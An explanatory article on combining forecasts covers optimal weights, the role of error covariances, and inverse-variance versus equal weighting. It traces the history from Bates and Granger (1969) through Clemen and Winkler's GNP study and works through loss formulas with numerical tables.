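# Forecast combination with and without covariances between forecast errors, from Bates and Granger to hierarchical reconciliation

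## What are forecast combination weights, and where do error covariances enter?

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank might have one inflation forecast from a statistical model, another from its staff and a dozen more from a survey of private economists. It can take a weighted average of these forecasts instead of choosing one. It multiplies each forecast by a weight and adds the results. The weights are fractions that sum to one.

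A well-known precedent for combining forecasts is Francis Galton's observation, at an ox-weighing competition in 1906, that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the ox's actual weight. In their review *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) credit the method's modern popularity to Bates and Granger's *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969). Bates and Granger worked with forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that a combination of two forecasts can have a smaller average squared error than either one. By Wang and colleagues' count, almost 14% of published forecasting papers concerned combinations by 2021.

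The theoretically optimal weights depend on how large each forecast's errors tend to be and on how far the errors of different forecasts move together, which the covariance measures. Combining two forecasts helps less when they go wrong on the same occasions and in the same direction than when they go wrong independently. Practitioners mostly leave the covariance out, and Elliott and Liao (2025) observe in *Combining Forecasts* that they rarely prefer the theoretically optimal weights to a simple average.

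### Errors, variances and covariances

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The table gives six months of invented sales figures with two forecasters' forecasts.

| Month | Outcome | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Error 1 | Error 2 | Error 1 squared | Error 2 squared | Error 1 × error 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 48 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
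| 2 | 53 | 54 | 54 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 48 | 50 | 48 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 52 | 51 | 55 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 9 | −3 |
| 6 | 54 | 55 | 55 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Both forecasters' errors average zero over the six months in the table. A forecast is unbiased if its errors average zero in the long run, so for now we treat the table as the long run and call both forecasts unbiased. The mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors, is 2 for forecaster 1 and 4 for forecaster 2.

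The variance is the average squared distance of the errors from their mean. Since that mean is zero here, the variance equals the MSE. The two differ when a forecast is biased, because the MSE is the variance plus the square of the bias. If forecaster 2's forecasts had been one unit lower every month, the variance would still be 4 but the MSE would be 5. Elliott (2011) points out in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts* that a constant correction removes such a bias. The theory therefore concentrates on the variance.

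The covariance is the average product of the two errors, each measured from its own mean. Here it is 1. It is positive because the forecasters mostly miss on the same side, with month 5 as the exception. Its size depends on the units of the data, so statisticians often divide it by both standard deviations (the square roots of the variances, here 1.41 and 2) to get the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Here the correlation is 0.35. The errors of real forecasts usually correlate positively because, as Elliott explains, a shock that nobody could foresee enters everybody's error.

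### The best weight for two forecasts

Give forecast 1 the weight w and forecast 2 the weight 1 − w. Write y for the outcome, f₁ and f₂ for the forecasts and e₁ and e₂ for their errors. Because the weights sum to one, the error of the combination is the same weighted average of the two errors:

y − [w f₁ + (1 − w) f₂] = w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂

If e₁ and e₂ both average zero, so does this, whatever the value of w. The combination is therefore unbiased, and the weight with the smallest error variance is also the weight with the smallest MSE. Let s₁² and s₂² stand for the two error variances and s₁₂ for the covariance. Squaring the combined error and averaging gives its variance:

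V(w) = w² s₁² + (1 − w)² s₂² + 2w(1 − w) s₁₂

The covariance enters through the last term. When both weights are positive, a positive covariance raises the combination's variance and a negative one lowers it.

To find the best w, differentiate V with respect to w and set the result to zero:

2w s₁² − 2(1 − w) s₂² + 2(1 − 2w) s₁₂ = 0

Halve everything and gather the terms that contain w:

w (s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁₂) = s₂² − s₁₂

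Dividing by the bracket yields the optimal weight on forecast 1:

**w = (s₂² − s₁₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁₂)**

The bracket is the variance of the difference between the two errors. It is positive unless the two forecasters always make the same error, so the solution is a minimum. In the sales example, w = (4 − 1) / (2 + 4 − 2) = 3/4, and the combination has an error variance of 1.75, lower than the better forecaster's 2.

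If s₁₂ is zero, the weight becomes s₂² / (s₁² + s₂²). This is the inverse-variance weight, which makes each forecast's weight proportional to one over its error variance. In the example, it gives forecaster 1 two thirds instead of three quarters. The positive covariance shifts weight towards the more accurate forecaster because forecaster 2's error partly duplicates forecaster 1's. When the two variances are equal, neither forecaster is more accurate, so the optimal weight is one half whatever the covariance, according to the university lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts*.

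A teaching page, the Economics Network's *Forecast Combination*, gives an example with more unequal variances, 2 and 12, and a correlation of −0.6. The optimal weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the MSE falls to 0.77 because errors in opposite directions cancel. With a correlation of +0.6, the same formula gives weights of 1.12 and −0.12.

Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) show in *Too similar to combine?* that, with two forecasts, one weight turns negative whenever the correlation between their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.41 for this pair. They explain that highly correlated forecasts tend to miss on the same side, with the noisier one missing by more. The truth therefore probably lies beyond the better forecast, on the side away from the worse one. If the better forecaster predicts 50 and the worse one 45, the weights above give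 50.6, which is above both forecasts.

### More than two forecasts

With m forecasts, the error variances and covariances form a matrix with m rows and m columns, called the error covariance matrix and usually written Σ. The diagonal entries are the error variances of the individual forecasts, and the other entries are the covariances between each pair of errors. In the sales example, the first row is 2, 1 and the second row is 1, 4. If w now denotes the column of all m weights, the error variance of the combination is w′Σw. This is the sum of all the entries of Σ, each multiplied by the weight for its row and the weight for its column.

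Minimising this sum, with the weights held to a total of one, leads to a simple condition: every forecast's error must have the same covariance with the error of the combination. Suppose one forecast's error had a lower covariance with the combined error than another's. Moving a little weight to it would reduce the variance, so the weights could not yet be the best ones. Solving the condition gives the full-covariance weights:

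**w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)**

Here Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix and 1 is a column of m ones. Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by this column adds up each of its rows, so the weights are proportional to the row sums of Σ⁻¹. The denominator is the total of those row sums, and dividing by it makes the weights sum to one. The smallest attainable variance is one divided by that total. In the sales example, the rows of the inverse are (4/7, −1/7) and (−1/7, 2/7), and their sums are 3/7 and 1/7. The weights are therefore in the ratio three to one and the variance is 7/4, as before.

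With the true Σ, this combination can never do worse than the best single forecast, because the minimisation allows all the weight to go on that forecast. *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) proves this for any number of forecasts.

What inverting the matrix accomplishes is less obvious. Stevens (1995), in *On the Inverse of the Covariance Matrix in Portfolio Analysis*, gives an interpretation for the returns on financial assets which carries over directly to forecast errors. Take one forecaster's errors and regress them on the errors of all the others; that is, find the coefficients with which the others' errors best predict this forecaster's. Some variance remains that the others cannot predict. The forecaster's row sum in the inverse is then

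(1 − the sum of the coefficients) / the unpredicted variance

Inverting the covariance matrix separates the error a forecaster shares with the others from the forecaster's own error. For forecaster 1 in the table, the coefficient is 1/4 and the unpredicted variance is 1.75, which again gives (1 − 1/4)/1.75 = 3/7. If a forecaster's coefficients sum to more than one, its weight is negative.

The effect is easiest to see when forecasts are equally accurate. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, considers three estimates. Two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both. With equal variances, the inverse-variance rule gives each a weight of one third. The full-covariance weights are about 26%, 26% and 49%, so the two correlated estimates together get only slightly more weight than the independent one. The combined estimate's variance is 8.7%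 lower than under equal weighting.

### The same problem in regression and in finance

A forecaster can arrive at the full-covariance weights without writing down a covariance matrix at all. Granger and Ramanathan (1984), in *Improved methods of combining forecasts*, considered regressions of past outcomes on past forecasts. In one version the regression has no constant term and its coefficients must sum to one. With two forecasts it takes the form

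y − f₂ = w (f₁ − f₂) + residual

The residual is the error of the combination, w e₁ + (1 − w) e₂. Least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, picks the w that minimises the sum of squared residuals, which is the same minimisation as on the previous pages. On the six months of sales data, it gives 18/24, or three quarters. Granger and Ramanathan also tried dropping the constraint that the weights sum to one and adding a constant, which absorbs any bias in the forecasts. Wang and colleagues report that Granger and Ramanathan preferred this version. Its weights need not sum to one, so they are no longer the full-covariance weights.

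The same formula describes the minimum-variance portfolio, the mix of assets whose total return fluctuates least, if assets take the place of forecasts, returns the place of errors, and shares of the investor's money the place of weights. *Driver Identification and PCA Augmented Selection Shrinkage Framework for Nordic System Price* (2025), a paper on electricity prices, takes the formula as a known result from Harry Markowitz's portfolio theory of 1952. An investor normally weighs risk against expected return, but unbiased forecasts all have an average error of zero, so only the risk is left to minimise. A negative weight corresponds to a short sale, in which the investor sells a borrowed asset. The parallel is useful because researchers in finance have struggled for decades to estimate large covariance matrices, and forecasters have borrowed from their work.

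### Three rules and what each must estimate

The true variances and covariances are unknown, so a forecaster has to estimate them from a limited record of past errors. The rules for choosing weights differ in how much of this estimation they require.

| Rule | Weight on each forecast | Quantities to estimate | With 10 forecasts | With 20 forecasts | Weights in the sales example | Error variance in the example |
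|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/m | none | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2.00 |
| Inverse-variance weights | proportional to one over its error variance | m variances | 10 | 20 | 2/3, 1/3 | 1.78 |
| Full-covariance weights | proportional to its row sum in Σ⁻¹ | m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances | 55 | 210 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1.75 |

Equal weights and inverse-variance weights both leave out covariances, but they are different rules. Equal weights, as Wang and colleagues put it, ignore the precision of the individual forecasts as well as the correlations between their errors. If one forecaster has an error variance of 1 and another has an error variance of 9, equal weights give each 50%, while inverse-variance weights give the first 90% and the second 10%. The two rules agree only when all the error variances are the same. So a researcher who shows that the simple average beats full-covariance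 weights on some data set has not shown how inverse-variance weights perform.

Leaving covariances out does not always mean assuming that they are zero. Inverse-variance weights are optimal when the covariances are zero, but equal weights are optimal whenever all forecast errors have the same variance and all pairs of errors have the same covariance, even a large one.

Applied work often replaces each forecast's variance with its MSE in the inverse-variance rule, so that bias also lowers a forecast's weight. Both versions ignore the covariances between forecast errors. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) notes that inverse-MSE weighting uses only the diagonal of the error matrix, whereas a covariance-aware combination uses the full matrix.

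Full-covariance weights for m forecasts require estimates of m variances and m(m − 1)/2 covariances, one for each pair, so the number of estimates grows roughly with the square of the number of forecasts. Twenty forecasts require 210 estimates, and a forecaster with ten years of quarterly data has 40 past errors per forecast from which to make them. In the regression version, as Elliott and Liao stress, only m − 1 weights are free, because the weights must sum to one. Twenty forecasts then require 19 coefficients, but least squares computes these from the sample variances and covariances, so errors in any of the 210 estimates still pass into the weights.

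## How did leaving covariances out become common practice?

In 1963 the statistician George Barnard compared two methods of forecasting world airline traffic, measured in passenger miles per month. The Box-Jenkins method, then new, models a series from its own past values and past forecast errors. Exponential smoothing, an older method, averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. Box-Jenkins was more accurate, but as Clements (2017) recounts in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, a simple average of the two forecasts had a smaller error variance than either. The average weighted the forecasts equally, regardless of how large each method's errors were or how they moved together.

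Granger (1989) remarks in *Combining Forecasts – Twenty Years Later* that Barnard could have kept the better method and dropped the other. But the success of averaging the two raised the question of whether unequal weights would do even better, which Granger and John Bates took up in their 1969 paper.

### What Bates and Granger proposed

Bates and Granger objected to the habit of finding the best forecast and discarding the rest. They argued that the discarded forecast nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may rest on variables that the other forecaster did not consider, or assume a different relationship between the same variables. Wallis (2011), in *Combining forecasts – forty years later*, credits them with the first general analysis of how to combine forecasts.

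Bates and Granger included the covariance in their analysis. Clements explains that the obvious way to estimate their optimal weight is to replace the true variances and covariance with sums of the squares and products of past errors.

Bates and Granger also knew that forecasters' relative accuracy can change, and they suggested several ways of adjusting the weights in response to recent errors. On the airline data, they tried both estimates of the optimal weights and what Granger later called "some suboptimal weights". Their main conclusion was about combining forecasts in general, not about the covariance.

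Their names have nevertheless become attached to a rule without covariances. Hansen's lecture slides *Forecast Combination* (2010) present "Bates-Granger" weights as inverse-variance weights. Hansen derives them for uncorrelated forecasts but says they can work well in practice. A student who learns the method this way would not guess that the 1969 theory included a covariance. Hansen applies the rule to twelve similarly accurate models of US economic growth. Every weight is 0.08 or 0.09, and the combined forecast for the first quarter of 2010 is 4.4%, the same as the simple average.

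Another example from the 1969 paper gives an idea of how much the covariance mattered. Bates and Granger forecast an output index for the gas, electricity and water sector with two trend models. The linear model assumes that output grows by the same amount every year, and the exponential model by the same percentage. Clements reports a recalculation of their figures for 1950 to 1965, in which the squared errors add up to 263.3 for the linear forecasts and 84.4 for the exponential ones. Combining the two, with a weight of 0.16 on the poorer linear forecasts, lowers the total to 78.8.

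On the yearly errors in Clements's account, weights proportional to one over each model's MSE would have put 0.24 on the linear forecasts, for a total of about 81. The simple average would have scored about 110, worse than the exponential model alone. So nearly all of the improvement over the simple average came from accounting for the models' accuracy, and very little from the covariance. These figures rely on hindsight, since the weights are scored on the same sixteen errors used to calculate them.

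Both models made systematic errors. When Clements corrects for these by adjusting each forecast by the average of its own past errors, the best weight on the linear forecasts becomes −0.22. According to the annotated bibliography in Clemen (1989), *Combining forecasts*, Bates and Granger considered negative weights anomalous. Inverse-variance weights are always positive, so a forecaster who shares that view has a reason to drop the covariance even before testing whether it helps.

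### Large comparisons of weighting rules

Luck can decide the result of a test on only one or two series. Newbold and Granger (1974), in *Experience With Forecasting Univariate Time Series and the Combination of Forecasts*, used more than 100 macroeconomic series. They compared Box-Jenkins forecasts with those of cheaper automatic methods, including Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that follows trends and seasons. Box-Jenkins beat Holt-Winters on about two thirds of the series. They then combined the forecasts. Sung (2015) notes in *On the evolution of the forecast combinations and the pooling ideas* that they had extended the 1969 formula from two forecasts to any number.

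The weights that depended on estimated correlations performed poorly. Clemen summarises the lesson as advice to ignore correlations when estimating the weights. This advice carried some authority because Granger had helped to derive the full formula, which includes the correlations.

The Royal Statistical Society published the paper with a discussion, and much of the criticism there had nothing to do with correlations. Statisticians expected a forecaster to identify the process behind a series, model it and test the model. Several discussants argued that if combining a Box-Jenkins forecast with another forecast from the same series improved it, the Box-Jenkins model must have been wrong. Practitioners were friendlier. Sung quotes a Mr Craddock of the Meteorological Office as saying that combined long-range weather forecasts were better on average than those from any single method. A Mr Stern,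 who worked in industry, welcomed a way to handle "short, dirty time series" with tools that managers could understand.

Sung believes that slow computing also held back the combination of forecasts. Before statistical software spread in the 1970s, a researcher could wait up to 24 hours for the result of one regression, and a full covariance matrix for many forecasts took a great deal of calculation. That would have made simple rules attractive. But it does not explain Newbold and Granger's result, because they had done the calculations and the resulting weights produced poor forecasts.

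In the early 1980s Spyros Makridakis organised the M-competition, in which experts applied a wide range of forecasting methods to 1,001 economic series. The organisers included two ways of combining the methods. Both did well against the individual methods, and the simple average was the better of the two. In the published commentary Robert Winkler pointed out that the combinations also did well on most types of series. *Averages of Forecasts*, a follow-up by Makridakis and Winkler (1983), found that as more methods were averaged, accuracy improved and the choice of methods mattered less.

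The same two researchers tested unequal weights in *The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983), which shares its title with Bates and Granger's paper. They tried five procedures for estimating weights, using techniques from Newbold and Granger. Two of the procedures did better than the other three, and also beat the individual methods overall and the simple average of those methods. Clemen takes the results as confirmation that ignoring correlations is usually better.

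These results were evidence against using estimated correlations, but they did not support equal weights. Winkler and Makridakis's best procedures gave more weight to methods with smaller past errors, which improved accuracy. Later writers often conflated ignoring correlations with using equal weights, partly because inverse-variance weights and equal weights performed almost identically in one study.

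### Clemen and Winkler's test on GNP forecasts

In that study, *Combining Economic Forecasts* (1986), Clemen and Winkler used quarterly forecasts of US gross national product (GNP), then the standard measure of total output, from four econometric models. Three belonged to commercial firms, Wharton Econometrics, Chase Econometrics and Data Resources (DRI), and the fourth to the government's Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Each model forecast growth in nominal GNP, which includes inflation, and in real GNP, which does not, at one, two, three and four quarters ahead, for a total of eight cases.

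The data ran from 1971 to 1982, with 45 or 46 quarters in each case. For every forecast, Clemen and Winkler estimated the error covariance matrix from the preceding 20 quarters and used it to compute the weights. They scored every method on the same quarters, excluding those used only for fitting. This made the comparison fair but left at most 26 quarters to score in each case.

The forecasts nearly met the formula's assumptions. None of the 32 average errors differed significantly from zero, and correcting for them made the combined forecasts slightly worse. Most errors had little relation to those of the previous quarter. But the errors of different models were highly correlated. Clemen and Winkler calculated 48 correlations between pairs of models, ranging from 0.82 to 0.96.

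The table gives the MSE of the main methods, in squared percentage points of annual growth. The last column gives the single model that turned out to be most accurate in each case.

| Forecast | Quarters ahead | Full-covariance weights | Covariances set to zero | Simple average | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal GNP | 1 | 25.28 | 18.37 | 18.17 | 18.94 (Wharton) |
| Nominal GNP | 2 | 34.64 | 31.77 | 31.94 | 29.06 (DRI) |
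| Nominal GNP | 3 | 42.19 | 43.10 | 43.76 | 40.44 (DRI) |
| Nominal GNP | 4 | 76.54 | 50.94 | 47.91 | 44.67 (DRI) |
| Real GNP | 1 | 13.74 | 11.15 | 11.25 | 11.63 (Wharton) |
| Real GNP | 2 | 19.59 | 17.78 | 17.77 | 17.12 (DRI) |
| Real GNP | 3 | 27.09 | 21.88 | 21.85 | 20.09 (DRI) |
| Real GNP | 4 | 30.99 | 23.36 | 22.30 | 20.94 (DRI) |

Full-covariance weights did worst of the three combinations in seven of the eight cases. Setting the covariances to zero, which gives inverse-variance weights, lowered the MSE by 17.4% on average, and the simple average lowered it by 17.6%. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, the square root of the MSE was about 5.0 percentage points with full-covariance weights and about 4.3 with either of the simpler rules.

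The exception is nominal GNP three quarters ahead, where full-covariance weights had an MSE of 42.19, against 43.10 for inverse-variance weights, which set covariances to zero, and 43.76 for the simple average. This small advantage disappears in average absolute error, where full-covariance weights tied with the simple average at 5.32 points and inverse-variance weights did slightly better at 5.26.

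DRI alone was more accurate than any of these combinations in six of the eight cases, but nobody knew in 1971 that it would do so well. Clemen and Winkler argue for the simple average because it is nearly as accurate as the better models and doesn't require anyone to pick them in advance.

They also tried several ways of improving the full-covariance weights. When a combined forecast fell outside the range of the four individual forecasts, they replaced it with the nearest of the four. This lowered the MSE by 6.9% on average, much less than ignoring the covariances did. Giving recent errors more weight brought no large improvement, and neither did using only the last 5, 10 or 15 errors. Dropping the requirement that the weights sum to one didn't help much either. The regression that Granger and Ramanathan had recommended, with free weights and a constant, did worse on these data than the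 simple average in six of the eight cases. It did better for nominal GNP three and four quarters ahead.

Even two cruder rules beat the full-covariance weights. Putting all the weight on the model with the smallest error last time lowered the MSE by 12.2% on average, and putting it all on the model with the *largest* error last time lowered it by 10.6%.

Part of the trouble was that the estimated weights could become extreme. When errors are so highly correlated, a small change in an estimated correlation can move the weights a long way. Clemen and Winkler illustrate this with four cases in which they estimated the covariances from only five past errors. This is one of them:

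| | Wharton | Chase | DRI | BEA | Combined forecast | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (%) | 8.456 | 7.395 | 3.258 | 7.564 | −9.012 | 6.804 |
| Weight | −2.364 | 0.116 | 3.355 | −0.107 | | |

All four models predicted growth, but the combination predicted a severe contraction. It multiplied DRI's forecast, the lowest, by more than three and subtracted more than twice Wharton's, the highest. The simple average of the four forecasts was 6.67%, within 0.14 points of the outcome. Five quarters are far too few to estimate four variances and six covariances, so the method does not behave this way with 20 errors. But the main results came from those longer records, and some of the weights were negative there too.

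Clemen and Winkler wrote that the errors were clearly not independent and that they had never expected them to be. Independence, they wrote, "just happens to be an ad hoc assumption that works well" in this case, and probably in many others. They thought it more reasonable to assume that the forecasters were exchangeable, with equal error variances and equal correlations, under which the simple average is optimal. A Bayesian method that shrank the estimated covariance matrix towards this pattern did about as well as the simple average.

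Clemen and Winkler explained that setting the covariances to zero worked because it keeps every weight between zero and one, and because the four models were about equally accurate. For nominal GNP one quarter ahead, the models' MSEs over the scored quarters ranged from 18.94 to 21.57. Inverse-variance weights based on these MSEs would range only from 23% to 27%. The study therefore could not show whether inverse-variance weights are better or worse than equal weights when some forecasters are much more accurate than others. Clemen and Winkler suggested research on forecasters whose accuracy differs more, and more consistently. They thought regression weights might do better for such forecasters, although high correlations would still cause difficulties.

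Kang's *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (1986) reached a similar conclusion using simulations and nominal GNP forecasts from four well-known forecasters. The estimated weights were so unstable that the combinations often did no better than some of the individual forecasts or the simple average, and Kang recommended the simple average for practical use.

### Clemen's review and the received view

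By the end of the 1980s the literature had grown too large for most forecasters to follow. Clemen's 1989 review covered twenty years of it and included an annotated bibliography of more than 200 items. He described the results as "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts makes them more accurate. He added that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones, and that the simple average was the best or nearly the best method in many studies. On correlations, he relied on Newbold and Granger and on Winkler and Makridakis. He also listed his own study with Winkler, in which equal weights and a formula without correlations had both worked well.

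Some entries in the bibliography support the advice only under certain conditions. Bunn and Topping (1984) simulated two forecasts with correlated errors. Ignoring the estimated correlation improved the combination when there were fewer than 30 past errors, the correlation was positive and the two error variances were roughly equal.

Other entries describe unequal weights that beat the simple average. Ashton and Ashton (1985) studied *Time* magazine executives' forecasts of advertising sales. Weights based on the chief executive's opinion of each forecaster's precision improved on the simple average, but weights based on rank in the company did not. Agnew (1985) used a Bayesian weighting scheme to combine the forecasts of the Blue Chip panel of economists, and the combined forecasts did better than both the panel's average and its median.

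Clemen's review justified what publishers of economic forecasts were already doing. A survey run by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research had produced composite forecasts since 1968, a year before Bates and Granger's paper. Blue Chip had published its consensus since 1976, and the *Financial Times* regularly printed simple averages of economic forecasts.

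Companies were less consistent about combining forecasts. In a 1987 survey cited in Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001), 20% of them usually combined forecasts, 19% did so frequently, 29% sometimes and 32% never. Both Clemen and Armstrong suspected that many of the companies that reported combining forecasts meant an informal blending of opinions. Armstrong advised that equal weights are a reasonable starting point for anyone who wants a formal method.

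Clemen thought researchers no longer needed to justify combining forecasts, but still had to find out why the simple average works so well and under what conditions other methods work better.

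## How much accuracy is lost when true covariances are ignored?

Full-covariance weights may do badly on real data because of errors in the estimated covariances, so a poor result is little evidence of how useful the true covariances are. To measure that, we can assume the forecaster knows the error covariance matrix exactly and calculate how much worse the simpler rules do than full-covariance weights.

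### An example with two forecasts

If two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 4, their inverse-variance weights are 80% and 20%, whatever the correlation between their errors. The table shows the MSE of each rule at three correlations, and the last row shows a different pair of forecasts that are almost equally accurate.

| Error variances | Correlation | Full-covariance weights | MSE, full-covariance | MSE, inverse-variance | MSE, equal weights | Extra MSE from inverse-variance weights |
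|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0% |
| 1 and 4 | 0.5 | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.75 | 12% |
| 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 1.33, −0.33 | 0.80 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 64% |
| 1 and 1.21 | 0.8 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.968 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 1.6% |

At a correlation of 0.8, ignoring the covariance raises the MSE by 64% for the unequal pair and by less than 2% for the similar pair. For the unequal pair, the inverse-variance combination is worse than forecast 1 alone, which has an MSE of 1, whenever the correlation is above 0.31.

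The percentage loss follows a short formula. Write r for the correlation. Dividing the MSE under inverse-variance weights by the MSE under full-covariance weights and subtracting one gives

**loss = [r² / (1 − r²)] × [(s₂² − s₁²) / (s₁² + s₂²)]²**

The left factor depends only on the correlation and the right factor only on how unequal the variances are. The loss is their product, so it is large only when the correlation is high and the variances are unequal. For variances of 1 and 4, the right factor is 0.36, and the loss passes 10% at a correlation of about 0.47. For variances of 1 and 1.21, the right factor is 0.009, and even a correlation of 0.95 gives a loss of only about 8%. The formula squares the correlation, so −0.5 and +0.5 give the same percentage loss.

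In the last row, the two rules give the better forecast quite different weights, 73% and 55%, yet their MSEs are almost the same. For any weights that sum to one, the extra MSE is the squared distance from the best weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. That variance is only 0.45 here, and when two forecasts tend to be close together, the choice of weights has little effect on the MSE.

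Equal weights cost 56% in the first row, where there is no covariance to ignore. That loss comes entirely from ignoring the variances.

### Negative weights

In the third row, the correlation exceeds the threshold from Radchenko and colleagues, which is 1/2 for this pair (the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger), so the worse forecast has a weight of −1/3. When the correlation is exactly 1/2, forecaster 2's error is forecaster 1's error plus unrelated noise with a variance of 3, so forecast 2 adds nothing to forecast 1 and its weight is zero.

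Above that threshold, forecaster 2 tends to exaggerate forecaster 1's errors. At a correlation of 0.8, forecaster 2's error is 1.6 times forecaster 1's, plus noise u that has a variance of 1.44 and no correlation with e₁. The error of the combination is therefore

(4/3) e₁ − (1/3)(1.6 e₁ + u) = 0.8 e₁ − u/3

The negative weight subtracts some of the error that the forecasters share, so only 80% of e₁ remains, but it also adds a third of the noise. The variance is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, against 1 for the better forecast alone. The combined forecast is f₁ + (f₁ − f₂)/3, which corrects the better forecast by a third of the gap between the two.

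If the correlation were perfect, forecaster 2's error would be twice forecaster 1's, and weights of 2 and −1 would remove the error. With variances of 1 and 1.21, the weights would be 11 and −10, and they would swap if forecaster 2 were the slightly better one. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, regard such instability as an important reason why estimated weights perform poorly in practice.

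Two equally accurate forecasts never receive a negative weight, because that would require a correlation above one. With more forecasts, modest correlations can make a weight negative. Suppose five forecasts all have an error variance of 1. The first four have uncorrelated errors, and the fifth has an error correlation of 0.3 with each of them. In a regression of the fifth forecast's error on the other four, each coefficient is 0.3. The coefficients sum to 1.2, which is more than one, so the fifth forecast's weight is negative. The full-covariance weights are about 27% on each of the first four and −8% on the fifth. They give an MSE of 0.246. The simple average of all five has an MSE of 0.296, which is 20% higher. Averaging only the first four gives 0.250, nearly as good as the optimum.

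Many users refuse negative weights for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A negative weight makes no sense as a share of trust, and it can put the combined forecast outside the range of the individual forecasts. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, note that non-negative weights resemble probabilities and that requiring them assumes every forecast contributes something positive. According to Radchenko and colleagues, people usually set negative weights to zero.

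Ruling out negative weights is a milder restriction than ignoring covariances. For variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.8, the best non-negative choice puts all the weight on forecast 1 and gives an MSE of 1.00, compared with 0.80 for the unrestricted optimum and 1.31 for inverse-variance weights. In this example, a forecaster who knows the covariance can avoid more than half of the loss from ignoring it without using negative weights.

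Requiring non-negative weights does discard some of the covariance, though. Zou and colleagues apply a result from portfolio theory by Jagannathan and Ma (2003) that the best non-negative weights equal the unrestricted weights computed from a covariance matrix with some entries reduced. In the example, the covariance falls from 1.6 to 1.0 and forecaster 2's variance from 4 to 2.8. The full-covariance formula then gives forecaster 2 a weight of zero.

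### When nothing is lost

A simpler rule is optimal when its weights give every forecast's error the same covariance with the error of the combination, which is the condition for full-covariance weights.

With equal weights, the covariance between forecast i's error and the combined error is the sum of row i of the covariance matrix, divided by m. **Equal weights are therefore optimal exactly when every row of the matrix has the same sum.** Elliott states this result, and *Is it optimal to combine forecast with a simple average?* (Chan and Pauwels, 2015) derives an equivalent condition from the same first-order argument.

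The condition covers more than the familiar case of equal variances and equal covariances. In one of Elliott's examples, four forecasts have equal variances, and each has a correlation of 0.4 with two of the others and 0.1 with the third. Every row sums to 1.9, so the simple average is optimal even though the correlations differ. The variances can differ too, as in this matrix:

| | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 | Forecast 3 |
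|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Forecast 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Forecast 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

Every row of the error covariance matrix sums to 4. Forecast 3 has the largest error variance, but its errors covary less with the others', and the two effects cancel exactly, so equal weights are optimal. Their MSE is 1.333. Inverse-variance weighting gives forecast 3 less weight because of its variance but ignores its low covariances, which raises the MSE to 1.359. Using the variances alone can therefore give a worse forecast than ignoring both variances and covariances.

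With inverse-variance weights, the covariance between forecast i's error and the combined error is proportional to the sum of cov(i, j)/var(j) over all forecasts j, including i. **Inverse-variance weights are optimal exactly when this sum is the same for every forecast.** For two forecasts, the sums are 1 + s₁₂/s₂² and 1 + s₁₂/s₁². They are equal only if the covariance is zero or the variances are the same, and the loss formula gives zero in the same cases.

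With three or more forecasts, ignoring covariances can lose accuracy even when the variances are equal. Inverse-variance weights are then equal weights, which are optimal only if every row of the covariance matrix has the same sum. The five forecasts in the earlier example have equal variances, but the fifth row has a larger sum than the others, and the loss from averaging is 20%.

In practice, the row sums would be exactly equal only by coincidence. Elliott argues that the loss changes smoothly with the matrix's entries, so it is also small for matrices close to one of these cases. Such cases are also scattered widely among the possible covariance matrices.

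### Why a shared shock shrinks the gain

Elliott (2011), in *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict*, splits each forecast error into a shock that no forecaster could have foreseen and the forecaster's individual error. The shock is the same for every forecaster. The individual errors are uncorrelated with the shock but may be correlated with one another.

A shock common to all the forecasts enters the combined error in full because the weights sum to one. The MSE is the variance of the shock plus the variance of the weighted sum of the individual errors. The shock therefore adds the same amount to the MSE of every combination and doesn't affect the optimal weights. The larger its variance, the smaller the percentage gain from choosing the best weights.

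Elliott considers three forecasters whose individual errors have variances of 1, 5 and 5 and covariances of 0.2. The optimal weights are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The table shows how much accuracy the simpler rules lose under these assumptions when the weights contain no estimation error.

| Standard deviation of the shared shock | MSE, full-covariance weights | Extra MSE, inverse-variance weights | Extra MSE, equal weights |
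|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.5% | 69% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.0% | 31% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 7 | 49.8 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

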